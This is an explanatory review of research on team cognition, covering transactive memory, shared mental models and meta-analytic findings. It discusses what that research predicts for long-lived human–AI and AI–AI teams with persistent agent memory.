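# Team cognition research and what it predicts for long-lived human and AI teams

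## What team cognition is and what it means for an AI agent to remember

Team cognition is the knowledge held across a team that lets its members anticipate one another and coordinate. Psychologists and management scholars have studied it since the early 1990s in cockpits, hospitals, combat units and boardrooms. Nearly all the evidence comes from teams of people, but some teams now include AI agents that keep information from one task to the next. Whether the human findings apply to these teams depends on what a team gains from its past.

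Two airline pilots who have flown together forty times before might see a hydraulic warning come on during descent. The captain remembers that the first officer used to work in aircraft maintenance and asks her for a diagnosis. Neither pilot says who will keep flying and who will open the checklist, because both expect the same division of labour.

The captain's question relies on a transactive memory system, which is the division of knowledge among team members and their shared awareness of who knows what. The directory is the part that records what each member knows or can do, and the first officer's maintenance background is one entry in it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea in 1987. In the 1990s, Richard Moreland and colleagues used it to explain why teams that had trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained individually. *The Cognitive Underpinnings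 of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) describes three aspects of such a system: how specialised the members' knowledge is, how well they coordinate its use, and how much they trust one another's knowledge.

When two pilots split flying and reading the checklist without discussing it, they rely on a shared mental model, the overlap between members' understandings of the task and of the team. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas brought the idea into team research in 1990, after observing that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. In this implicit coordination, members adjust to one another without saying so because each can predict what the others need. Pilots on approach have little time for slower forms of coordination. They are a tightly coupled team, which means their actions depend so closely on one another that one member's change or error quickly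 affects the rest. To measure a shared mental model, researchers often ask each member to rate how closely pairs of task concepts are related, then compute how well the members' answers match. They can also score the answers against an expert's, since two pilots may agree about a fault and both be wrong.

The forty flights measure team familiarity, which is how much experience members have working with one another, usually averaged over pairs. If a cabin chief whom neither pilot has met joins the crew, there are three pairs and the average drops to about thirteen flights. Familiarity is an amount of shared history rather than knowledge, though that history may produce both the directory and the overlapping picture, and perhaps other things such as trust or bad habits. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in a follow-up also titled *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*,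 cite a 1989 study by Barbara Kanki and Clayton Foushee in which a history of flying together contributed to a crew's cognition and communication.

A directory is useful only if team members know different things, while a shared model is useful because they know the same thing. Real crews need both. A captain can do without the first officer's knowledge of hydraulics, but the two must agree on who is flying. The two lines of research nevertheless developed separately, and only four of the 65 studies that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus collected examined both.

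### How strongly team cognition goes with performance

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from their 65 studies, which covered 3,738 groups and about 18,000 people. Team cognition correlated at .38 with performance, at .43 with teamwork behaviour such as planning and coordinating, and at .37 with motivational states such as cohesion. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues repeated the analysis on 128 studies and found correlations of .35 with performance and .38 with behaviour. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) again found .35 for performance, from 107 studies of 7,778 teams.

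These are one finding, which barely changed when the number of studies nearly doubled, rather than three separate confirmations. Each update started from the 2010 database, and the 2017 estimate for performance already used 107 correlations from 7,775 teams, so the 2017 and 2021 figures almost certainly come from the same evidence.

A correlation of .35 means that about 12% of the variation in performance (.35 squared) goes along with variation in team cognition. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 61 in every 100 teams in the better half on cognition will also be in the better half on performance, compared with 50 by chance. That is a real advantage, though plenty of well-coordinated teams still do badly. The correlation is also respectable for the field, since earlier meta-analyses put the correlation between team cohesion and performance between .17 and .31.

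The researchers corrected the headline correlations upward for measurement error. The raw averages are .33 in the 2010 analysis and .30 in the 2017 one. The true correlation also varies across settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that it lies between .17 and .59 for the middle 80% of them, so the figure for any particular kind of team could be far from the mean.

Much of the work since 2010 has tried to explain that spread. The correlation is .44 when people rate the team's performance and .31 when the measure is objective, such as a simulation score. It also varies with the type of team, from .51 for project teams, such as engineering groups, to .36 for decision-making teams and .32 for action teams, which would include flight crews.

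It is unclear whether transactive memory or shared mental models matter more. In 2010 transactive memory was ahead, at .44 against .32. In 2017 the order reversed, with shared mental models at .39 and transactive memory at .29, although transactive memory was still the better predictor of teamwork behaviour. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that newer studies look at more specialised and distributed teams, which depend more on a common picture of the task. That may be right, but the ranking is a poor basis for advice about which kind of knowledge to build, because it reversed when the database doubled.

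Niler and colleagues sorted the studies by the composition of the team and by how its members worked with one another and with outsiders.

| Condition | Correlation with performance | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Members differ in gender, age, race or similar | .42 | 8 |
| Members alike in these respects | .32 | 12 |
| Team depends heavily on outsiders | .41 | 17 |
| Team fairly independent of outsiders | .32 | 66 |
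| No clear line of authority | .35 | 74 |
| Clear formal leader | .28 | 13 |
| Members work at the same time | .36 | 70 |
| Members work at different times | .22 | 6 |
| Members work in the same place | .35 | 62 |
| Same place, but virtual communication | .23 | 10 |
| Members in different places | .27 | 3 |

The paper predicted that cognition would matter most when a team has little else to hold it together. The rows on outsiders and authority fit that prediction, but those on time and place contradict it. The abstract misleadingly lists dispersion among the conditions that strengthen the link, while the results show a weaker link in dispersed teams. Once the analysis controlled for the kind of cognition and how researchers measured it, only dispersion still clearly explained differences between studies. These cells are small, but they are relevant to AI colleagues, which work through a screen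 and often when nobody else is working.

Knowledge and performance were about as closely correlated in new teams as in old ones. The correlation was .31 for teams that had worked together for hours, .30 for weeks, .38 for months and .30 for years. Familiarity may still matter, because older teams may have more of the knowledge.

Most of this evidence can't show that team cognition causes good performance, because researchers typically measure both in a set of teams and check whether they are correlated. Success might come first, since a team that wins may learn from winning or simply think better of itself. Many studies of transactive memory use Kyle Lewis's questionnaire, which asks members what they believe about their team's specialisation, credibility and coordination, and in some studies of team cognition the members also rate their own performance. Capable members could also produce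 both good shared knowledge and good results without one causing the other. Influence probably runs in both directions too, with interaction building shared knowledge that then guides further interaction.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus offer two pieces of evidence that partly address these worries. First, cohesion and teamwork behaviour together account for 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raises this to 18.4%. (The gain shrank to five points in the 2017 update.) This is evidence against the idea that cognition is just cohesion under another name. It doesn't rule out differences in ability, which the calculation leaves out, and the calculation combines correlations from separate meta-analyses of different teams. Second, they found almost the same correlation in experiments (.35) as in other studies (.36). This offers limited reassurance, because an experiment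 shows cause only for what the experimenter varied. If researchers assign teams to different training and then measure both mental models and scores, the link between models and scores is still a correlation. Experiments that vary whether members learn a task together come closer to a causal test.

### What can persist in an AI agent

A persistent agent is an AI system that works on many tasks and carries stored information or a fixed role from one to the next. One example is the dot, a personal assistant that OpenAI extended to ChatGPT's Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots take on ongoing responsibilities and learn what matters to the user. A dot might notice that the television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner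 approves. This requires a record of the purchase that lasts for weeks.

A human–AI team has at least one person and one AI agent who depend on each other's work. A dot and its owner are a human–AI team if they depend on each other in this way. In an AI–AI team, all the working members are AI agents, even if a person oversees them.

The record of the purchase could be stored in several places. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 framework for how agents learn after deployment, classifies memory by where experience is physically stored, and the location matters a good deal for teamwork.

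A model's weights, the numbers set during training, contain general knowledge and skill and are the same in every copy of the model. They contain nothing about a particular colleague unless someone keeps updating them after deployment. This is possible but awkward, because changes are expensive, hard to locate and hard to undo, and new learning can overwrite old. In studies that edited one fact after another directly into a model's weights, performance degraded after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits.

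The context window is the text the model can currently see. Anything in it can affect the next action immediately, but the window is limited in size and ends with the session. The model also builds internal states from this text as it works. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems typically discard these states at the end of a request. Even if they were kept, a different model couldn't read them.

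Agent memory usually means information that an AI agent saves outside its model weights and reads back in later tasks. It may consist of plain notes, database tables, or an index that finds the entries closest in meaning to the current query. This information remains after a session ends, and people can inspect it and correct individual entries. Notes in plain language can also pass to a newer model.

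Saving an entry does not guarantee that the agent will use it, however, because the search may rank it too low to be retrieved. Accumulated memory can also lower performance. In one configuration tested in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning*, keeping the memory raised scores by about 7 percentage points after 64 training dialogues, compared with resetting it, but lowered them by about 14 points after 256 dialogues. Periodic consolidation roughly halved the size of the memory, but the final effect was still negative.

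Finally, an agent can keep a role, such as a standing instruction to act as the team's software tester. A role contains no experience, but it gives colleagues a stable basis for predicting what the agent will do. Even if the agent forgets everything overnight, colleagues can still keep it in their mental directory of who does what.

### Private, shared and mixed memory

When a team has several agents, someone has to decide which memories each agent can read. With private memory, each agent reads and writes only its own store. Huang and colleagues say this isolates agents strongly and makes checking easier, but leads agents to save the same things many times over. In a trading system they cite, each agent has its own memory so that it can keep a consistent attitude to risk, and the agents exchange selected opinions instead of their full records.

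With shared memory, all agents read and write a common pool, so they need to send far fewer messages. But the pool also fills with clutter, and agents may contradict one another in it or act on old entries. In one system the survey describes, an agent that talks to the user could give a wrong answer because it read the shared record before a slower reasoning agent had updated it.

Mixed memory gives each agent a private store and access to a shared one, with some rule for what goes where. Companies have a reason to want this, because what an agent learns on one team's confidential project shouldn't turn up in another team's work. Asana's *How AI Teammates Build Memory*, the firm's own account of its product, describes agents that take feedback from several people and work across projects, and whose memory must respect the same access limits as the work itself.

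Some designers have borrowed directly from research on people. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) presents a system in which an agent's memory has one part for past events, one for procedures and one that the designers label transactive, which serves as a stored directory. The mixed version keeps each agent's task history private and shares the procedures. Its transactive part has private and shared forms and includes statistics about the team.

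A shared store gives agents access to the same entries, but it doesn't guarantee a shared mental model, which is an overlap in understanding. Two agents can search the same store, retrieve different entries and act on incompatible understandings of the task, much as two pilots with the same manual can.

In this literature, "memory" does not always mean something that lasts. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents serving several users handle information appropriately, compares private, shared and hybrid memory, but the notes it tests exist only within a single run. Such a test can show how information spreads through a team, but not what a team gains by staying together.

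### When software counts as the same teammate

We can usually tell whether the human colleague who arrives on Monday is the one who left on Friday. This is less clear with an AI agent, which can change models over the weekend, lose its memory store, or return as two agents.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes cases where it is hard to tell one agent from another. An agent might begin on one version of a model and then receive new weights, new instructions and new conversations until none of the original parts are left, like the ship of Theseus. Someone can also copy the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far, and if two full copies keep working, there is no obvious fact about which one is the original. Observing their behavior may not help much either, since two instances can behave alike while pursuing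 different goals.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's continuity lies in its identity, its memory and its "executable body", the code it acts through. On this view, the agent can persist through changes to both the model and the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) uses the same three parts. Identity covers the agent's stated properties and commitments, memory holds experience that the agent may revise, and the body supplies actions and procedures. The paper also outlines a way to test whether an agent survives a move, by asking it the same questions before and after, but leaves that study for future work.

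Team cognition depends on which of the teammates' expectations still hold after an agent changes, so it probably isn't necessary to settle which agent is the "real" one. Different changes break different expectations. After an upgrade, the agent may remember every past project while its colleagues' directory has gone out of date, because the agent is now better at some tasks and makes new kinds of mistakes at others. After a reset, the directory may still be accurate because the agent's skills are the same, but the agent has lost the agreement that everyone thought they had reached last week. After a copy, both agents know everything up to the split, but unless they share a store, neither knows what the other learns later, and a person who briefs one may assume the other has heard. Researchers who report results for "the same agent" over several weeks therefore need to state whether the model,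 the store or just the name stayed fixed.

### What a file could carry

Easy copying makes an agent's identity unclear, but it also allows a test that nobody can run on people. Researchers can't separate knowledge from history in a human crew, because they can't give a new first officer the memories of forty flights she never flew. They can do something close to that with agents, by copying an experienced agent's store into a newcomer that has never worked with the team. If the newcomer does as well as the veteran, the gain came from stored knowledge, but if it does worse, the store is missing something from the veteran's history.

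If an agent's weights don't change, its past work can affect what it does after a session ends only through something that somebody saved or through changes in its surroundings, including its teammates. Interaction may still be the best way to produce a good file, but a careful person might have been able to write the same file in advance.

Human members, by contrast, change in ways that no one writes down. Forty flights change a captain, and months with an AI agent may change what its owner bothers to check. A directory looks easy to put in a file, but well-founded trust in a colleague's judgement and the timing that lets two people act together without speaking look harder to record. This difference also matters to an overseer, a person or system outside the working team that must understand, check and if necessary stop it, because an overseer can at least read a file.

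For each finding about human teams, we need to ask whether the benefit of working together comes from stored knowledge that an agent could receive in a file or requires a history of interaction.

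## How groups learn who knows what, with and without an AI member

How people build and use a directory of who knows what determines whether a line in a file, such as "used to repair aircraft", can replace the experience of forty flights together.

*A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) compares this process to the way linked computers share information. Members learn who knows what, pass new information to whoever should hold it, and, when they need an answer, go first to whoever probably has it. In a cockpit, for example, the captain might hear early on that the first officer worked in maintenance. When the airline circulates a bulletin about a faulty hydraulic pump, he skims it and leaves the details to her. When the hydraulic warning comes on, he asks her before he opens the manual. If she replies that she only ever worked on engines, he corrects his idea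 of what she knows and reads the next pump bulletin himself.

Passing on information can go wrong without anyone noticing. If the captain and first officer each leave the bulletin for the other to read, neither reads it, and the crew may only find out during a descent.

People build a directory of who knows what from several kinds of evidence, which *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) describes for couples. They guess what a stranger knows from sex and age. They can also agree on who will handle a subject, so the partner who offers to pay the bills becomes the one who knows about money. They infer knowledge from what the other person reveals, such as a fondness for zoos, and from who had access to the information. For example, whoever took the phone call about Saturday's party presumably knows where it is.

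Groups learn who knows what mostly by talking. In *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021) reviewed 64 studies and found that groups form transactive memory systems by communicating about expertise and update them by learning from later exchanges. They also found that groups can develop and use such a system without members talking directly to each other.

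Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, point out that members need working habits for sharing their different knowledge as well as a good directory of who knows what. The habits and the knowledge reinforce each other, since a member who can rely on a colleague for one subject has time to go deeper into another.

### Couples, strangers and radios

Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 dating couples at a Texas university, who had been close for about 20 months on average. They kept some people with their partners and paired others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair memorised 64 words or phrases from seven categories, including food, history and television, and expected to take a test together. The experimenters told some pairs which partner was the "expert" in each category, using a division taken at random from an earlier participant's answers, and gave the other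 pairs no plan.

Partners studied the cards without talking, spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, and then separately wrote down what they remembered. A pair's score was the number of items that at least one partner recalled.

| Pair | No imposed division | Imposed division |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

(The paper also prints a second set of averages for strangers, 25.43 and 30.78, but its test statistics fit the figures in the table.)

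The imposed plan lowered the couples' scores by about a quarter. Strangers scored slightly higher with the plan, but that difference could easily be chance. Without the plan, couples outscored strangers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the experiment's later fame might suggest. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about .10.

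The couples did have a directory. Partners agreed on who was more expert in 5.5 of the seven categories, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 by chance. It is less clear that they used it to split up the list. Across all pairs, both partners recalled about 5 items and only one partner recalled another 23. Chance would produce a similar overlap, since two people who each remember a random 17 of 64 items will have four or five in common on average. How much each partner remembered explains why couples without a plan did better and couples with one did worse.

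The most specific clue is a result the researchers did not predict, from an analysis of only 21 pairs. When the plan happened to assign people a category they already considered their own, those in couples recalled 17% of its items, while those paired with strangers recalled 28%. Wegner and colleagues compare this to a tennis stroke that falters when the player starts to analyse it. Whatever the explanation, a manager who gives an established team a chart of responsibilities may disrupt an arrangement that already works.

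The memory experiment never let partners question each other, so it could not test how people use a directory to decide whom to ask. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, either individually or in groups of three. A week later, everyone worked in a three-person group to recall the procedure and then build a radio. People who had trained in groups kept the same partners, while those who had trained individually joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

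The researchers then studied videotapes of the groups to find out why. They concluded that training together helped mainly by fostering a transactive memory system. Its signs included members remembering different parts of the job, working together smoothly and trusting one another's knowledge of radios. But people who train together also get used to talking to one another, for example, and better communication might have produced both the signs on the tape and the better radios.

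In a 2000 study, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained the members of some groups individually and then gave them written information about one another's skills. These groups built radios about as well as groups that had trained together, and better than groups whose members had trained apart without the information. Training together had helped people learn who was good at what, and they could also learn this from the written information.

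This may be the most important of the early experiments for AI, because it is the nearest human equivalent to giving a new agent a copy of an experienced agent's notes. The groups with written information did better than other groups trained apart, which suggests that at least some of the benefit of a shared past is information that someone can write down and hand over. This result gives us much more reason to expect a stored profile of colleagues to help an agent.

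The result has limits. The experimenters could describe the members' skills accurately because they had observed them. The groups did one short job, so the members' skills had no time to change and nobody had to correct the file. Radio assembly is also close to the ideal task for a directory. Lewis and Herndon expect transactive memory to help most when a group can divide the work, shares a goal and can check whether the result is right, and assembling a radio meets all three conditions. The file also described people to other people, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would act on such a file or whether anyone could write an accurate one about an agent.

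### What Lewis's questionnaire measures

Most researchers who study working teams use the questionnaire from Lewis (2003), *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, because they can rarely film those teams doing an assigned task such as building a radio. The questionnaire's 15 items cover specialization, credibility and coordination, which correspond to the signs Liang and colleagues looked for on videotape. Lewis tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of MBA students and 27 teams from technology companies.

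A high specialization score doesn't show that members agree about who knows what, or that anyone can find the right person under pressure. A team that defers to a confident colleague who is usually wrong will still score well on credibility. Lewis and Herndon point out that a team may also score well on coordination because it follows a fixed schedule or a boss's orders.

They therefore argue that researchers should infer a transactive memory system only when all three signs appear together. Even then, the scores are indirect evidence. A rising specialization score can't show that a directory is growing, and a coordination score doesn't measure how efficiently questions reach the right person.

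The questionnaire's biggest omission is accuracy, meaning whether members are right about who knows what. Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, measured this directly in long-standing groups, along with how far members agreed about one another's knowledge. King (2017), in *Measuring Transactive Memory Systems Using Network Analysis*, instead mapped who trusted, enjoyed working with and coordinated with whom in 39 student teams, but concluded that these measures were not valid in their current form. The questionnaire has remained the standard, and its weaknesses matter more when one member is an AI that sounds confident and follows instructions.

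### Teams that include an AI

*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of transactive memory in teams with an AI member. The researchers observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with an AI in a simulated clinical environment. They examined whether taking information from the AI or from a colleague was associated with suggesting new hypotheses and speaking up, two behaviours that matter in a crisis.

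Getting information from the AI was positively linked to both behaviours, but only in higher-performing teams, while getting it from human colleagues was negatively linked to both regardless of team performance.

The study was observational, so it can't show that clinicians should question the AI more and one another less. The better teams may have known which questions to ask it. Team members may also question one another most when they are confused, or when they need routine facts that don't lead to new ideas. The result held only for higher-performing teams, which counts against the hope that adding a knowledgeable machine will fix a team that works badly. This fits the idea that a source of knowledge helps only those who know how to use it, though a single observational study can't establish that.

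*Leading Teams in the Digital Age* (Larson, 2021) describes an experiment on what happens when an AI joins an existing team. Sixty-three small teams (149 people) did one round of problem-solving and creative tasks by themselves, then two more rounds with a newcomer called Vero. Larson randomly assigned Vero to help with the task, with teamwork, or with both. Vero was actually a hidden person following a script, so the experiment tested how people respond to a teammate they believe is an AI, not how well an AI performs.

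Members' expectations of Vero influenced how the team's transactive memory developed. People disliked Vero when it helped only with teamwork, but did not mind it managing the team as long as it also contributed to the task. This makes some sense, because a teammate who supplies no knowledge of the task adds little to the team's sense of who knows what.

Two papers from October 2026 study generative AI systems in everyday use. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 regular users, 11 of whom used these systems daily or almost daily. The interviews averaged 29 minutes, and the researchers compared the answers with Lewis's three signs.

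On specialization, users had a fair idea of what the AI could do, while the AI learned something about them during a conversation and then forgot it. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again", one user said. On credibility, users relied on the AI to polish text whose content they had already checked, but they verified facts that it supplied. On coordination, users gave instructions and the AI carried them out, which one user compared to a boss and an employee. Work organised like this might run smoothly without any transactive memory, for the reason that Lewis and Herndon give.

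A study of fourteen experienced users can show what kinds of relationship exist, but not how common each kind is. Meske and colleagues also conclude that generative AI lacks a lasting directory of its partners, which is better read as a description of the products these people were using. Persistent agents such as OpenAI's dots keep information between sessions and can start tasks themselves, so the complaints about forgetting and passivity may already be out of date for some users.

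In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) used a survey of 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. The students rated 27 statements about their own abilities and their partnership with generative AI. A statistical analysis sorted these statements into six scales, one of which combined specialization with coordination. The outcome measure was one yes-or-no question asking whether the student had ever thought critically while using generative AI for an academic task, for example by assessing its output. The researchers excluded students who answered yes but gave no clear evidence of how.

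Critical thinking correlated most strongly with the combined scale for specialization and coordination (.17), followed by a separate measure of how actively students reworked the AI's drafts (.14). Its correlation with credibility was close to zero (.03). In the researchers' model, familiarity with the AI was linked to critical thinking only through dividing the work with the AI and reworking what it produced.

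A correlation of .17 is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation. All the data came from students' own answers at one point in time, so they can't test the model's assumed order of events, which starts with familiarity. One figure also looks wrong. The paper drops a "collaboration" scale as non-significant at .094 but keeps confidence at .080, although both would be significant in a sample of this size.

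The survey also probably does not measure a transactive memory system as Lewis and Herndon define it. Their definition requires the three signs together, but Akgun and Toker analysed the scales separately and dropped credibility before building their model. The remaining scales may be closer to a measure of how deliberately students use a tool. Akgun and Toker did not measure what the AI knew about the students either, which is half of any two-way directory.

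### Where the comparison with a colleague fails

People specialize because nobody has time to learn everything. The first officer has spent years learning about engines, so the captain can leave the subject to her. A general-purpose model has been trained on text about engines, tax law and Renaissance painting, so the team's directory of who knows what could list the AI under every topic. That would not help members decide when to ask it.

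People can learn what an artificial teammate is good at when its abilities are distinct. In *Task Allocation in Teams as a Multi-Armed Bandit* (Marjieh, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024), people divided blurry images, noisy voice commands and anagrams between themselves and two bots. The participants worked out who was good at what, and in some cases did as well as standard algorithms for balancing exploration against using what one already knows. A general-purpose model's strengths are harder to learn because they may not match named subjects and an upgrade can change them suddenly.

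An agent's entry may be better based on what it has access to than on what it is supposed to be good at. If only one agent can read the laboratory database, people have a clear reason to ask it about laboratory results, even after its model changes. But they still have to remember to ask. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation*, a 2026 paper on training clinicians, warns that information held by an AI "may never surface" if people don't know to ask for it.

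Users also have trouble finding out what a model doesn't know. People learn much of who knows what from what others say about themselves, and a colleague who says "I only worked on engines" saves everyone time. An interviewee in Meske and colleagues' study complained that the AI "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". Colleagues bluff too, but their teammates can usually learn their reputations.

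The users kept the AI in their directory of who knows what, but noted which kinds of request needed a check. This is sensible, but checking removes part of the benefit of relying on the AI, just as a captain would gain much less from having a first officer if he had to look up everything she told him.

The comparison also fails in the other direction if the AI has no directory of what each person knows. One user said that colleagues who know his work can start a conversation at a different level, and another said that colleagues come to him when he has the relevant expertise. An AI without a directory can't do either, nor can it forward a new document to the person who needs it or suggest asking someone in accounts instead. Agent memory could supply the missing entries, and some designers already give agents stored profiles of their peers. The radio experiment gives some reason to expect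 a written profile to help at the start, but a person or process would have to keep it accurate as people learned new things and changed jobs.

### Asking the AI instead of a colleague

When people ask a colleague a question, they may get an answer, and they also learn something about what that colleague knows. If a captain asks an AI about a pump instead of asking his first officer, he doesn't learn that she only knows engines, and she doesn't learn that he is worried about the pump. The crew could lose track of who knows what even if all the AI's answers are correct.

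Interviews by Meske and colleagues provide some evidence that people often approach generative AI before they approach other people. But the researchers had chosen interviewees who use it regularly, and at least some of the questions would never have gone to a colleague. One interviewee described moving to AI from search engines, which doesn't weaken a team's knowledge of who knows what. The study didn't count questions before and after people adopted AI, or test whether they could still name the right expert.

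Other findings point to related losses. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation* describes research in which people in human–AI teams kept to minimal exchanges about the task, without the fuller discussion found in effective human teams. Meske and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Andreas Fügener and colleagues, in which AI advice made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each of them. Small groups benefited from the AI, but larger ones could perform worse. If everyone consults the same source, people may have less reason to learn who knows what, because their knowledge differs less.

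In the better teams in the ICU study, taking information from the AI was associated with more speaking up. Meske and colleagues cite the study as showing that access to AI knowledge leads team members to share more, but that overstates an observational result that held in only some of the teams. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that asking a machine must make people quieter with one another.

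AI might also repair the directory. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a 2026 framework, proposes that AI systems could map expertise and make people aware of who knows what, even in scattered teams. For two decades, companies have had software that infers expertise from emails and documents. Such a map is attractive because it needs no deliberate upkeep. In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) argues that transactive memory has failed to spread beyond small, stable teams because busy people stop updating it. This may exaggerate the work involved, since people who work together often update their directories without trying, but it is plausible for a large company whose staff seldom meet.

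Sundaresan proposes a system that retrieves what people know as well as showing who knows it. In his example, Alice is stuck on a problem with a login system. Her AI assistant searches a store of knowledge built up from Bob's work with AI and, without Alice and Bob speaking, gives her reasoning that Bob recorded three months earlier, with his name attached. Sundaresan has built a prototype but hasn't measured its benefits.

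Seeing Bob's name on the answer might add to Alice's directory by teaching her that he understands login systems, much as the written information taught the radio builders about one another. Or she might learn only that her assistant can find things out. The difference would matter when Bob's store didn't contain the answer. Sundaresan accepts that such stores capture only part of what people know, so this will sometimes happen. A trial could test what Alice learned by asking her a few months later, without her assistant, whom she would call about a login problem.

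## Whether AI agents work better when they remember one another

A human team keeps its directory of who knows what mostly in its members' heads, but AI agents can keep theirs as a table of numbers, which researchers can copy, scramble or delete between tasks to see what changes. Several groups ran such tests in 2026. Memory of colleagues changed which agent got the question or the job, but it improved the work much more in some tests than in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether an agent hands the job to the colleague it picks or only asks for advice.

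### From a success rate to a choice

The simplest directory entry is a success rate:

success rate = tasks on which the agent succeeded ÷ tasks it worked on

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* uses this formula in LLMA-Mem, its three-part memory system, and updates the rate after every task. A directory can also hold a separate rate for each kind of task, which is useful because an agent that is good at fixing a single file may be bad at changes across a whole codebase.

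A raw success rate makes an agent look perfect after one lucky result. One remedy is to start every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent that then succeeds on 17 of 22 tasks scores 18/24, or .75. A newcomer that succeeds on its first two tasks also scores .75 (3/4), although we know much less about it.

Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, deals with this by subtracting half a standard deviation from each score as a penalty for thin evidence. The experienced agent then scores .71 and the newcomer .65, so the experienced agent gets the job. (An agent keeps the job itself unless a colleague's score beats its own by more than .05.)

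A bandit rule usually does the reverse, adding a bonus for uncertainty. The name comes from a gambler who has to spend some coins to find out which of several slot machines pays best. With a bonus of the same size, the newcomer would win by .85 to .79. The bonus shrinks each time the newcomer gets a job, so the choice gradually shifts to whichever agent does best.

Caution avoids some bad handovers, but it can also keep a good newcomer from getting work. In Qiao's system, only the agent that does the job gets a new result in its record, so an agent that is never picked can't show that it is good. Qiao argues that the system's losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, which is the standard result for bandit rules. But that result depends on trying uncertain options, which a penalty for uncertainty discourages.

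Language models also tend to try too few peers when they choose for themselves. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found that they often commit to one too early and choose badly as a result. The paper proposes MACE, a bandit rule that makes the choice for them.

### Better choices without better answers

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) describe PeerMem, which saves what MACE has learned about each agent and reloads it when the same agents return.

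The questions came from HotpotQA, where each question draws on two passages. Six agents, all copies of one model, received one passage each. Two got the evidence and four got passages that didn't help, and nobody told them which was which. The same two agents held the evidence throughout, so past experience was a good guide to whom to ask.

Each agent first answered from its own passage. Then, in each of three rounds, it picked an agent (possibly itself), read that agent's latest answer and revised its own. MACE made these picks using nine features, including how much the two agents' answers differed and how well earlier picks of that peer had turned out, plus a bonus for uncertainty. It kept a separate record for every combination of asker and peer.

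After each revision, the program compared the new answer with the correct one and rewarded the choice of peer with half the improvement in the asker's score plus half its new score. Going from a completely wrong answer to a perfect one earned 1, and abandoning a perfect answer for a worthless one earned −0.5. An agent that already had the right answer earned 0.5 for keeping it, whichever peer it read, so some of the rewards carried little information about the peer.

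MACE learned on the first 40 of the 80 questions, and Chu and colleagues then compared three starting points on the other 40. Warm memory kept each record under the right agent's name, cold memory started empty, and shuffled memory attached the records to the wrong names. MACE kept learning in all three conditions. They ran the experiment 12 times each on Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with a new random assignment of passages for each run.

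The study measured choices by regret, which is the gap between the average reward an asker earned from its best peer and the average it earned from the peer it picked, added up over all picks. It measured answers by F1, which scores how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, here from 0 to 100.

| Memory at the start | Regret, Qwen | F1, Qwen | Regret, Gemma | F1, Gemma |
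|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random picks | 73.5 | 31.6 | 32.4 | 13.8 |
| Cold | 53.3 | 34.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 |
| Shuffled | 53.3 | 33.6 | 26.7 | 14.4 |
| Warm | 49.4 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 15.1 |

Compared with a cold start, warm memory cut regret by 7.4% on Qwen (95% interval 2.1% to 12.8%) and by 6.0% on Gemma (0.5% to 11.5%). It also raised how often agents read another agent that held evidence, by 4.9 percentage points on Qwen and 4.1 on Gemma. On Qwen, shuffled memory did no better than empty memory, so it mattered which agent each record named. The evidence for this is weaker on Gemma. The shuffle was also incomplete, because about a third of the records about evidence holders still pointed to an evidence holder.

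Warm memory did not clearly improve the answers. F1 changed by −1.26 points on Qwen (interval −3.15 to +0.62) and by +0.23 on Gemma (−0.57 to +1.04). On Qwen, even the average reward, which MACE is designed to maximise, was slightly lower, although this could be chance. Part of the reason is that MACE learns quickly from a cold start. On Qwen, its regret was already more than a quarter lower than with random picking, which left less for memory to improve.

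The rest of the benefit can disappear. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that memory makes an agent choose the right peer 5 percentage points more often, this peer has the right answer half the time, and the agent adopts its advice 27% of the time. The gain is 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.27, or about 0.7 of a percentage point.

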